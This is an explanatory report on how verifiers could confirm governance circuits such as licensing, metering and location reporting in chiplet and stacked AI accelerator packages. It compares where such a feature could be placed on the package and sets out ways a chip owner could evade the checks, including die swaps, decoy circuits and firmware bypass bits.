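# Verifying governance features inside chiplet, 2.5D and 3D-stacked AI accelerator packages

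## What a multi-die accelerator contains and what has to be confirmed

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that train and run AI models. Although people still call it a chip, each of the leading products of 2026 contains dozens of separate pieces of silicon, joined with very fine wiring and sealed into a flat square module that mounts on a circuit board. Engineers call the module a package and each piece of silicon a die.

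Researchers and legislators have proposed that AI accelerators carry a governance feature, which is a circuit and its firmware that let an outside party check or limit how the chip is used. The party doing the checking (the verifier) cannot see that circuit by looking at the package, and the party whose chips are being checked (the prover) may have reasons to leave it out, replace it or work around it. A package with dozens of dies from several companies is harder to check than one with a single die, because the verifier has to know which die should carry the feature, confirm that this die and not a substitute went into the package, and find out whether the rest of the assembly depends on it.

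### The parts of a package

Factories print circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and cut each wafer into dies. The printing machines can expose only a limited area at once, called the reticle, which caps the size of a die. A designer who wants more arithmetic circuitry than fits in one reticle needs more than one die. In a white paper, AMD (2024) gives two other reasons for using chiplets, which are dies designed to work with other dies in the same package. Smaller dies have higher manufacturing yields, and each function can be made with the process that suits it best.

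Compute dies do the arithmetic, and I/O dies handle the links to memory and to other chips. Some designers put these jobs on separate dies, but the large processor dies in Nvidia's Blackwell generation do both.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor dies. Each HBM stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die, which holds the stack's control and interface circuits. Through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires that pass through a die, carry signals and power up and down the stack. A wide connection links the base die to the processor, with 2,048 data lines per stack in HBM4, the newest generation on sale.

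The substrate, the rigid laminate at the bottom of the package that connects everything to the circuit board, cannot carry wiring that dense, so the dies need a layer with finer wiring between them and the substrate. One option is an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon or organic material that lies under all the dies. Another is a silicon bridge, a small piece of silicon that sits only under the seam between two dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes most advanced chips, offers both under the name CoWoS: CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer, CoWoS-R an organic one and CoWoS-L silicon bridges. Intel's bridge technology is EMIB, and the newest version, EMIB-T, adds through-silicon vias so that power can come up through the bridge.

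Microbumps are tiny solder joints that attach the dies to whatever lies beneath them. Their spacing determines how many connections fit. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), a review of the packaging industry's main conference for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a spacing of 45 micrometres for Intel's Granite Rapids server processors. Intel has since validated about 36 micrometres and is testing 25. Below 25, according to the review, each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely.

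Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces, each with copper pads set in oxide, and joins them directly, copper to copper and oxide to oxide. The connections can then sit much closer together, and heat passes through more easily. Samsung engineers reported at the same conference that hybrid bonding inside an HBM stack lowered the stack's thermal resistance by about 19 per cent compared with thermocompression bonding. Memory makers have a strong reason to want this, because they need to remove heat from the coming stacks of 20 and 24 dies.

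In a 2.5D package, dies sit side by side on an interposer or over bridges, and in a 3D package they are stacked on top of one another. Most accelerators combine the two, since their 3D HBM stacks sit in a 2.5D layout. The difference matters to a verifier because side-by-side placement leaves every large die with at least one face that no other die covers, while stacking puts some dies entirely underneath others.

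### Counting the dies in real products

TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart and sells the analysis, opened the processor in Nvidia's HGX B200 server board, which it calls the GB100. It found two GPU dies, which TSMC had made on its 4-nanometre process, and eight HBM stacks from SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker. Each stack held eight memory dies and a separate controller die underneath, the base die. The sum is

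2 + 8 × (8 + 1) = 74 dies.

These are early findings from a teardown that TechInsights had not finished, but a count of this kind is hard to get wrong, and it comes from physical specimens rather than Nvidia's own account.

The count of 74 is a minimum because it excludes the silicon bridges under the dies. TechInsights identified the GB100 as the first commercial use of CoWoS-L, a packaging method that uses such bridges. A test package for linking processors by light, which the chip designer Marvell showed in 2026, illustrates how much silicon an interposer can contain. It had one processor die and six dies of supporting electronics on top, with six optical dies, six electrical bridges and twelve capacitor dies embedded in the interposer below. The interposer therefore held 24 of the 31 pieces. Marvell built the package as a demonstration, without memory stacks, so this ratio shouldn't be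 applied to a Blackwell. It does show that the interposer, which most diagrams draw as a plain slab, can hold most of a package's parts.

Bridges will not always be made of passive silicon, which contains wires and perhaps capacitors but no transistors. Ahmad and colleagues list active bridges and embedded voltage regulators on Intel's roadmap and judge TSMC to be further along with both. A bridge with transistors could in principle hold a governance circuit, or a circuit that interferes with one, so a verifier would have to account for it as another die.

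The number of dies per package has already risen within the Blackwell generation. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron memory stack from the later B300 model, which has twelve memory dies on a logic base die and holds 36 gigabytes. Eight such stacks and two GPU dies would come to 106 dies.

Rubin is the newest Nvidia package on the market. It has two compute dies and eight HBM4 stacks, according to Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging*, a June 2026 report for the German magazine Hardwareluxx. Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors (Mujtaba 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*). Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* lists 288 gigabytes of memory, or 36 gigabytes a stack, the same as Micron's twelve-die stack. If Rubin's stacks also have twelve memory dies, the total is again 106 dies, plus any I/O dies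 and bridges. Schilling also reported that Nvidia had cancelled Rubin Ultra, a version with four compute dies, because of packaging problems, which suggests that the number of large dies in one package will not keep growing indefinitely.

AMD's Instinct MI300X, released in 2023, goes further with stacking by combining 2.5D and 3D construction. AMD's white paper gives no breakdown, but it is well known that eight compute dies sit on top of four I/O dies, joined to them by hybrid bonds, and that the I/O dies share an interposer with eight HBM stacks. The package therefore has twelve logic dies, compared with two in the GB100, and the four underneath handle all the traffic to memory and to the outside. AMD's current competitor to Rubin, the MI455X, carries 432 gigabytes of HBM4, 50% more than Rubin. That would mean twelve stacks if each holds 36 gigabytes.

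### Who designs, makes and assembles the parts

No company does all of this. The GB100 involves at least three companies: Nvidia designs the GPU dies, TSMC makes them, and SK hynix designs and makes the memory.

| Part | Who designs it | Who makes it | Who joins it to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies (GB100) | Nvidia | TSMC | TSMC's CoWoS-L process |
| HBM stack | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | The same company, which also stacks the dies | The packaging plant, which attaches the finished stack |
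| Custom HBM base die | The accelerator firm or a design house such as Marvell | A foundry, on a logic process | The memory maker, which stacks its own dies on top |
| Interposer or bridges | TSMC (CoWoS) or Intel (EMIB) | TSMC or Intel | TSMC or Intel |
| Substrate | The packaging firm with the accelerator firm | Specialist laminate makers | The packaging plant |

Two of the parts listed in the table are changing, and one is the base die. Until now HBM has followed a specification from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, that fixes the interface between stack and processor, so any memory vendor's stack works with any compliant processor. Marvell's custom HBM keeps the memory dies but replaces the base die with one that a foundry makes on an advanced logic process. This base die can hold the memory controller, monitoring circuits and other custom logic, and Marvell claims that it frees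 about 60 per cent of the processor area that memory interfaces now take up. Nvidia has announced custom HBM for Feynman, a future generation of its GPUs. Accelerator designers are starting to put their own control circuits in a part that used to be a standard product from memory makers.

The packager can also vary. Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging for version 9 of its in-house accelerator, the TPU. A verifier who had learned to work with TSMC's records and factories would then need the same access at Intel.

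AMD also plans to combine its own chiplets with two kinds of outside die: third-party dies, which come from another vendor and connect through standard interfaces, and third-party adapted dies, which mix AMD's circuitry with the vendor's. In either case one of AMD's own dies, the anchor, acts as the root of trust, the component that the rest of the system relies on for security. Individual chiplets may add identification and attestation (a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs). AMD describes this ecosystem as still missing many of its standards, so the plan is better read as intent than as a description of shipping products.

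### What a governance feature would be

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main proposals, following a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. With location verification, a chip reports where it is, so its owner can show that nobody has diverted it to a country under export controls. With usage reporting, the hardware gives a trustworthy account of how much computation a training run used. With offline licensing, the accelerator runs only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, and stops when the licence runs out.

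*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals for on-chip metering into three physically different designs. The first, put forward by the researcher James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the compute die. Each block gates some essential logic and holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up to 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, an earlier accelerator. The second design is a separate guarantee processor that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure between the accelerator and the outside world and monitors all instructions and data that pass. The third and cheapest reuses the H100's existing performance counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined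 opponent because firmware can reach those counters and Nvidia built them for debugging.

The governance feature to be confirmed might be ten thousand tiny blocks of logic, a whole extra component, or firmware running on circuits that every chip of that type already has. On a package with Rubin's transistor count, one of Petrie's blocks would account for about one in every 8.4 million transistors.

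Nobody has published a working prototype of a metering feature, so there is nothing to inspect yet. Ansari's ratings come from a literature review, without experiments, but the literature is consistent on this point. Ansari cites one estimate that a leading chip firm would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in the field have it. Anyone testing a verification method today therefore has to use some other circuit.

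### Whether any law requires one

As of early December 2026, no law or international agreement in force appears to require a governance feature inside an AI chip. The nearest candidate, the US Chip Security Act, was close to passage.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose support the leadership needed agreed to it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on the whole defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century.

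Enacting the Chip Security Act would not by itself put a new circuit in any die. Eastland's sources said the bill changed little in the final negotiations, so the version its Republican sponsor offered in June is a fair guide, though the final text may differ. That version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips that go abroad. On-site audits, location checks by network ping, or periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for would qualify. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reads the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as letting Commerce choose among these options, and the official summary in CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) fits that reading. The June text expressly does not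 direct Commerce to require kill switches or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also does not direct Commerce to place the duty on companies that only fabricate the chips, which would exclude a foundry such as TSMC but cover Nvidia or AMD.

A stricter stage might follow. Commerce would have up to two years to assess enhanced mechanisms, including their resistance to tampering, and up to two more to require them, so Rehman puts the outer limit at about four years after enactment. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to take ten additional employees, who would handle regulations, licence applications, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress. This suggests that little physical inspection is planned so far.

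Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November, however, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its software that can track where the processors are.

### Four claims and how each can fail

If this Act's later stage or a treaty does impose a requirement, a prover who presents a sealed package as compliant is making four claims: that the right die is in the package, that this die contains the governance feature, that the feature works, and that the accelerator cannot do its work without it. Even excellent evidence for one claim can leave the others unproven.

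A die swap defeats the claim that the package contains the right die. Somebody replaces the approved die with one that lacks the feature or carries an altered version of it, either while dies travel from the factory to the packaging plant or later, by reworking a finished package. The way the assembler joined the parts determines how late a swap is physically possible. The difficulty also depends on the part. A substitute compute die has to match one of the most complex objects anybody manufactures, so the only plausible sources are the original designer, running a second version of its own masks, or a state with its own advanced factory. A substitute memory stack is more plausible, because the JEDEC interface is designed to make stacks from different makers interchangeable, and an accelerator with the wrong base die might run without any sign of trouble.

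A verifier may also need trusted references for more than one legitimate die design. TechInsights found SK hynix memory in the B200 and Micron memory in the B300, and a verifier with a reference for only one would raise a false alarm over the other.

A die can come from the named designer and factory, have a correct serial number, and still lack the governance feature, because the designer left the circuit out of some production runs or a late revision removed it. Even perfect records of each die's path from wafer to package would not reveal this omission, because no die was substituted. Only evidence about the circuit itself can confirm that the feature is present.

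The claim that a feature works is false if the feature is a decoy, meaning a circuit that responds correctly to tests but neither controls nor observes the accelerator's real work. For example, a licence checker might verify every signature correctly and reject every forgery, but have an output line that connects to nothing the compute units need. A meter might count the operations of a small test unit and never see the main arrays. Ordinary testing will usually catch simpler failures, such as a manufacturing defect or an owner disabling the feature in firmware, but it won't catch a decoy. To detect one, a verifier has to follow the connections from the feature into the rest of the die, which is a much larger job than finding the feature.

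The claim that the accelerator cannot do its work without the feature is false if the work can bypass it, even when the feature is genuine and guards something. Multi-die packages create more ways to do this. A limit on one of two compute dies does not restrict the other. A guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator's traffic misses whatever leaves by a link that does not pass through it, and the number of links is growing. A custom base die can act as a second memory controller with extra memory attached, and Marvell's optical connections start inside the interposer. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much performance is lost by sending all of a chip's traffic through such a processor, and a designer who finds the loss too great will be tempted to let some traffic bypass it.

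How much of this last claim a verifier needs to confirm depends on the feature. For licensing, the verifier needs to confirm all of it, because a licence doesn't restrict use if the accelerator can ignore it. Location reporting requires less. An accelerator may go on computing with its location circuit switched off, as long as someone who will act on it learns that the reports have stopped. The June text of the Chip Security Act takes this approach by allowing the final rule to require a report to Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed where it should. The verifier still needs assurance that the location circuit and the compute dies remain in the same package, because a circuit moved to another machine would go on reporting the approved address.

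## Choosing which die should carry the mechanism

The location of a governance feature determines which company has to cooperate, how many dies in each package the verifier must check, and whether somebody could build a working accelerator without the feature. The feature could be placed in the compute die, the I/O die, a separate security chiplet, the base die of an HBM stack, the interposer or bridge, or a device outside the package.

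Much of the published thinking about placement comes from one proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), the design described earlier that puts a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor that also signs statements about the traffic it reads, and an enclosure that wipes the secret keys if anyone breaks in. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), works through the possible positions for the processor. It is a design study on paper, and the prototype it mentions only measures an accelerator's power draw.

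### The compute die

A feature on the compute die has the widest access. It can read instructions and memory, count operations, and stop the arithmetic units directly. Signals that stay on one die are also much harder to intercept or alter than signals that cross a package. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine to change the logic on a finished die, and would have to repeat the work on every chip.

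Petrie and Aarne's strongest argument for putting the guarantee processor on the main die is that it would share masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of a circuit, with the arithmetic units. Every die printed from those masks would therefore carry both. If the processor were instead a separate part added during assembly, a prover could divert some of the accelerators before that step and end up with working chips that never had the feature.

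The argument covers only dies made from one set of masks, and a designer can order a second set. A revision that changes only the wiring layers needs new masks for those layers alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, gives some reason to think such a change would be hard to hide. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a mask change, because software enforces approvals and several layers of staff sign off. That helps if the staff can talk to the verifier, but much less if the prover is the government of the country where the factory is.

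Chip firms routinely blow fuses on finished dies to switch off defective sections and sell the result as a cheaper model. The same technique could also switch off a governance block that every die physically contains. Shared masks are therefore good evidence that the circuit is present, but not that it works.

The designer must also decide whether to concentrate the feature or spread it out. Petrie and Aarne point out that a deeply integrated feature is harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit and harder to move to another product. As a compromise, they suggest a dedicated block on the die with a published design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the source of the security-block design described earlier, instead spreads the feature out, which leaves no single block to bypass.

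Spreading the feature could also help an inspector who opens a sample die. If a prover had disabled half of ten thousand blocks, an inspector who checked ten at random would have a 0.5¹⁰ chance, or about one in a thousand, of finding only sound blocks. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a disabled block, and that the prover made the change inside the blocks and not in a shared signal that holds them all open.

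The quickest option adds no silicon and instead uses new firmware, which with Nvidia's help could turn the GPU System Processor into a guarantee processor. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them form the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. But outsiders would struggle to audit firmware on a proprietary chip, and secure boot, the start-up check that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, has a known physical weakness. On an unprotected device, an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage at the right instant can make the check accept unauthorised code.

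New silicon takes years. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding a feature to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. From data on Nvidia's installed base by the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch for the previous generation to lose its usefulness at the frontier:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst.

The estimate counts from when the manufacturer begins active work, so a firm that started in January 2027 would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034. The development time is rough. The replacement time assumes that computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would keep the old chips relevant for longer. Ansari's figures from the previous section total five and a half to eight years, so the two estimates agree at the long end. Under both, older accelerators would still run smaller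 jobs without the feature.

### The I/O die

The mechanism can be placed on an I/O die only in packages that have separate I/O dies, such as AMD's MI300X. It could meter traffic to memory and out of the package from there, refuse to open links to other accelerators, or withhold memory. It could not count operations directly, because work that stays in a compute die's caches never reaches the I/O die.

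Petrie and Aarne do not list the I/O die among their positions for a processor on the data path, but their argument about masks partly applies to it. If the feature shares masks with the memory and link circuits, every I/O die made from those masks includes it, and the accelerator is useless without I/O dies. A prover could still make a second version of the I/O die, which would be somewhat easier than making a second compute die because I/O dies can use a less advanced process. TSMC made the MI300X's I/O dies on a 6-nanometre process and its compute dies on a 5-nanometre one.

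The I/O die's slightly larger features also make it easier to image once it is exposed. In the MI300X, however, it is hard to expose because it lies under the compute dies. The verifier would have to account for all four of the MI300X's I/O dies, since a mechanism that works in only one does not affect traffic through the other three. Adoption would take about as long as for the compute die, because both need a new design and a new product generation.

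### A separate security chiplet

A chiplet that only runs the governance feature is the easiest die to audit. It can be small and simple, and it doesn't need the newest manufacturing process. Its designer can publish the full design without revealing an accelerator firm's trade secrets, and inspectors can then compare that design with scans of randomly chosen units. The same chiplet design could also be used in accelerators from several companies. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and comparing the outputs, though they warn that this gives a saboteur more parts to compromise.

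The disadvantage of using a chiplet follows from the mask argument, because a chiplet is a separate part that an assembler can leave out or replace with a lookalike. A verifier therefore needs good control over assembly, much more than for a feature on the main die.

Confirming that a chiplet is genuine and in its proper place may tell a verifier very little. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier who finds an open-source root of trust in a chip must still confirm that the rest of the chip uses it, because it could be a decoy. One test is whether the accelerator would still train models at full speed if every wire between the chiplet and the other dies were cut. If it would, the chiplet places no limit on the accelerator's use, however carefully the verifier has confirmed the chiplet's origin and design. For a feature that restricts use, a separate chiplet is worth verifying only if the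 accelerator cannot run without it.

A designer can create this dependence with keys. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming a cluster, each guarantee processor makes a session key, encrypts it for approved partners and loads the keys it receives into the circuits that decrypt incoming data. An accelerator without a valid guarantee processor cannot read what its neighbours send. But this dependence exists only because the neighbours encrypt their data, so a prover who bypassed the chiplet in every accelerator of a cluster could let them exchange unencrypted data without any loss.

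Another option is for the chiplet to hold the key that unlocks the accelerator's firmware or tuning data, without which the chip will not work properly. Petrie and Aarne consider this for enclosures that destroy the key when someone opens them, but they note that an adversary who obtains the firmware once can unlock every device, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

A required data path is the most demanding arrangement. Petrie and Aarne call a component an interlock if all data and instructions must pass through it on their way into the accelerator. The accelerator depends on the interlock throughout operation, whereas a firmware key matters only at start-up. The interlock must therefore keep up with the link it sits on. For Nvidia's H100, they give bandwidths of about 3,000 gigabytes a second between processor and HBM, 900 over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs,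 and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection towards the wider network.

They also estimate what it would cost to encrypt each of these flows. At roughly 75 operations per byte, on a chip capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, the HBM traffic would need

3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11 per cent

of the chip's computing power. NVLink would need about 3 per cent and PCIe about 0.5. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. An interlock that only reads the data and leaves encryption to other hardware would be easier to build.

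### A chiplet that is present but bypassed

No accelerator on sale has a governance chiplet to bypass, so this example is invented. A package holds two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and a licensing chiplet. The chiplet checks a signed licence and drives one wire, E, to each compute die. E is 1 while the licence is valid and 0 after it expires. The specification requires the compute dies to run only when E is 1. Inside each compute die, however, the designer has built

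run = E OR D,

where D is a bit that firmware can set. If anyone asks, it is there for debugging.

During the acceptance test, D is 0. The verifier loads a valid licence and the accelerator runs. When the licence expires, E drops to 0 and the accelerator stops. The verifier sends the chiplet a random number, and the chiplet returns it with a correct signature. An X-ray shows the chiplet in place with all its solder joints, and when a laboratory opens a sample, the chiplet's circuit matches the published design.

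After the inspectors leave, the prover loads firmware that sets D to 1, so E OR D equals 1 whatever E is. When the next licence lapses, the chiplet correctly records the expiry, but both compute dies keep running at full speed.

The only physical evidence is an OR gate of about six transistors in a compute die that has tens of billions. The verifier wanted a chiplet to avoid auditing the compute die, but still has to audit it, or at least trace wire E from the point where it enters the die.

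Suppose the designer replaces E with a firmware key that the chiplet releases at start-up. Setting D no longer helps the prover, because the compute die has no code to run without the key. But the prover may be able to copy the unlocked firmware from one unit and load it into the rest, unless the compute die rejects unencrypted firmware, which again requires logic in that die.

If all external links are routed through the chiplet and the compute dies have no other usable link, the dies can fetch data only through the chiplet, whatever bits the firmware sets. The verifier then has to establish whether another link exists, which is largely a question of wiring and can mostly be checked from the interposer's layout without reading the compute die's logic. A chiplet on a required data path is harder to engineer than one that sends an enable signal, but much easier to verify.

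### The HBM base die

Petrie and Aarne considered programmable logic in future HBM a promising place for a guarantee processor. There, the processor would have direct access to the model's weights and the gradients used to update them. It could take snapshots of memory and recheck a random fraction of the accelerator's calculations. Every leading accelerator needs HBM, few companies can make it, and it varies less between products than most other components. When they wrote in April 2025, HBM had little or no programmable logic, although memory makers were trying to add it.

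HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell, has a base die made on a memory process, but with HBM4 the memory makers have begun moving it to a logic process, the kind used for processors. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in its own foundry at 4 nanometres, while SK hynix uses TSMC, according to Kwon (2026) in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*. ZDNet Korea's *삼성전자, '맞춤형 HBM' 두뇌에 2나노 첫 적용…성능 우위 총력* reports that the SK hynix die is made at 12 nanometres. Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, reports that Micron has confirmed TSMC as the maker of its next-generation base die. This implies that the current one is made elsewhere, by most accounts in Micron's own factories.

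*Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies* (Wang, 2026) describes three different manufacturing paths. A verifier who put a feature in standard HBM4 would thus need three reference designs from three sets of factories.

A base die made on a logic process has room for a governance circuit, but the circuit still has to be added. The standard base die mainly relays data between the memory above it and the processor beside it. The memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, has so far remained on the processor.

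Custom base dies can take over the memory controller, as Marvell's design does. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC konkretisiert die Fertigung der Base Dies* reports that TSMC plans to make custom base dies for HBM4E, the next generation of HBM, on its 3-nanometre N3P process. Samsung is designing its own on 4- to 2-nanometre processes, with functions that the customer chooses. On 26 August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, which puts the memory controller in a base die designed for Nvidia's products.

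A feature next to that controller would pass the dependency test almost automatically. An accelerator cannot do useful work if its memory does not respond, and no debugging bit on the compute die can change that. But each package has eight or more stacks, so the feature has to work in all of them, or sensitive data can stay in the stacks where it doesn't.

Reading the data is less secure than withholding it. Petrie and Aarne mention that an accelerator's own programs could protect data from snooping by encrypting it before writing it to HBM. A prover could do the same to stop a monitor in the base die from reading the data. Their 11 per cent figure is a rough estimate of the overhead of doing this thoroughly, and lighter scrambling would add less.

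Control of the base die is also shifting. Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden* cites a Korean newspaper's report that Nvidia wants one uniform base die for NVHBM, made at TSMC, whichever company supplies the memory on top. Kwon adds that Samsung has not yet signed a contract with any customer to use TSMC this way. If the plan goes ahead, a verifier would have one reference design instead of three. Nvidia and TSMC would then control both the compute die and the base die, so the base die would no longer provide an independent check on them.

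The base die of an HBM stack is awkward to inspect because it lies at the bottom. Hardwareluxx's *SK Hynix konzentriert sich auf Fertigung und Kühlung von HBM* gives the footprint of an HBM4 stack as 12.8 by 11 millimetres, with 16,148 microbumps underneath and more than 20,000 through-silicon vias. Replacing a whole stack is more plausible than altering the base die inside one, at least while stacks follow a common standard. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, report that buyers in China have desoldered HBM from GPU packages to get round export controls. This shows that stacks can be removed, but not that an accelerator works with a replacement. A custom interface would narrow the choice of substitutes.

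Memory makers have a reason to resist putting the mechanism in HBM, because it could make their product less reliable. Patel and colleagues, citing data from large cloud companies, call HBM failures the leading cause of GPU failures. *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) quotes a Micron engineer as saying that about 90 per cent of the silicon in a typical GPU package is memory and that one bad memory die puts the whole package's reliability at risk. A governance circuit that sometimes locked a stack by mistake would add to these failures. ZDNet Korea expected custom HBM to spread with HBM4E, probably in 2027, so the base die could not carry a governance feature widely before then, and replacing older accelerators would take years more.

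### The interposer or bridge

A passive interposer or bridge has no transistors, so it cannot count, sign or switch anything. It is useful to a verifier as evidence, because its wiring shows which dies connect to which. A verifier still needs to establish those connections when a security chiplet sits on a required data path.

An active bridge could place the governance feature on the links between dies. Depending on its position, it could monitor, and perhaps interrupt, traffic between two compute dies or between a compute die and one memory stack. The packaging firm would make the bridge, so if Intel packaged dies made by TSMC, the feature would come from a different manufacturer than the dies. Removing the bridge would require lifting the dies above it.

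All of this remains speculative. Petrie and Aarne leave the interposer out of their list of positions, and Baker and colleagues mention it only as a place where a monitoring device would be very difficult to fit. Active bridges are mostly still at the planning stage, so this option would probably take at least as long as a new compute die. The feature an inspector needs to check would also be at the bottom of the package, under everything else.

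### Devices outside the package

Baker and colleagues argue for keeping the checking hardware separate from the hardware it checks. A feature built into an AI chip inherits that chip's supply chain, and the verifier may trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. Improving the feature's security can delay or change the whole chip, which runs against the maker's commercial interest. Makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

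The record of existing security features supports their caution. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Intel is not a neutral source on AMD, but the count includes its own products.

An external device avoids much of this. Both sides can vet one simple design, buy it through a supply chain chosen for security, and fit it to accelerators already in use. It also spares the verifier most of the work of identifying dies, because an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box.

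Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface card, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Data centre operators can already replace it with another maker's card, as Amazon does, and current models handle 100 gigabytes a second. The card could log traffic or refuse to connect unapproved machines. A server's management module would be even easier to replace, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

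The weakness of monitoring at the card is that it handles only about a thirtieth of the data that an H100 exchanges with its HBM. A monitor on the memory link would record far more, but Baker and colleagues judge that tapping this link, or the links between AI chips, would be very difficult. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, and the monitor would have to replace or modify leading-edge components that move terabytes per second. Each HBM3E stack connects through more than a thousand wires, according to Patel and colleagues.

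The volume of traffic is a further obstacle. SK hynix claims more than 2 terabytes a second for each HBM4 stack, so eight stacks could carry more than 16 terabytes a second, and a tap would have to sample the traffic. In practice, only the compute die, an I/O die or the base die can monitor it, because it already passes through them.

A device outside the package has to infer what the accelerator did. Baker and colleagues list reconstructing a workload from such a device's records as an unsolved problem, and they expect external checks to suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. The device cannot read encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the keys. The verifier still has to check the package, because data could leave by a link that bypasses the device.

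An external module is easy to detach, so it needs an enclosure, which can surround one board, a tray or a whole rack. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but one breach frees all the accelerators inside from the mechanism, and a failed component may force someone to open it. Heat is a problem at every size, since a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne count four commercial devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top rating under the American standard for tamper resistance. Nobody has publicly broken them, but a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. An agreement that needs only evidence of tampering can rely on seals, cameras and random inspections.

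The main advantage of retrofitting is speed. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and a full retrofitted system in two to four if integration goes smoothly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that installers could add such a device at any point in a chip's life, but would need temporary physical access to the chip. Baker and colleagues add that narrow error margins could require one device per accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions.

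### Weighing the locations

For accelerators already in data centres, external devices and new firmware are the only choices, and a verifier who needs results before 2030 should start there. A future feature that restricts use seems best placed in a dedicated, published block on the compute die. Shared masks make the block hard to leave out, and an inspector who knows where it sits can concentrate on it and its connections. The base die becomes a serious alternative once it holds the memory controller. A separate chiplet is worth the extra control over assembly only if it sits on a data path the accelerator must use.

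| Location | What it could observe or block | Who would make it | Leaving it out or replacing it | Inspection | Time to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Instructions, operations and memory; can stop the arithmetic | The accelerator's foundry, mostly TSMC | Hard: needs new masks, though fuses or firmware could disable it | Hard across the whole die, easier for a known block | 3.7 to 7.9 years; less for firmware alone |
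| I/O die | Memory and external traffic, not operations | The accelerator's foundry | Needs a second version of the die, in every position | Hard where compute dies cover it | Similar to the compute die |
| Security chiplet | Only what the designer routes through it | Any trusted foundry | Easy to omit or bypass unless the accelerator depends on it | Easiest of the dies, but its connections also need checking | Needs a new package design, so similar |
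| HBM base die | Data in its own stack; could withhold memory if it holds the controller | Samsung, TSMC or Micron; custom versions mostly at TSMC or Samsung | Standard stacks are interchangeable, custom ones less so | Hard: under the memory dies, in every stack | After custom HBM arrives, about 2027, plus replacement of older chips |
| Passive interposer or bridge | Nothing | TSMC or Intel | Does not apply | Useful as a record of the wiring | Does not apply |
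| Active interposer or bridge | Traffic on the links it carries | TSMC or Intel | Hard after assembly | Hard: beneath the other dies | Unknown, probably longest |
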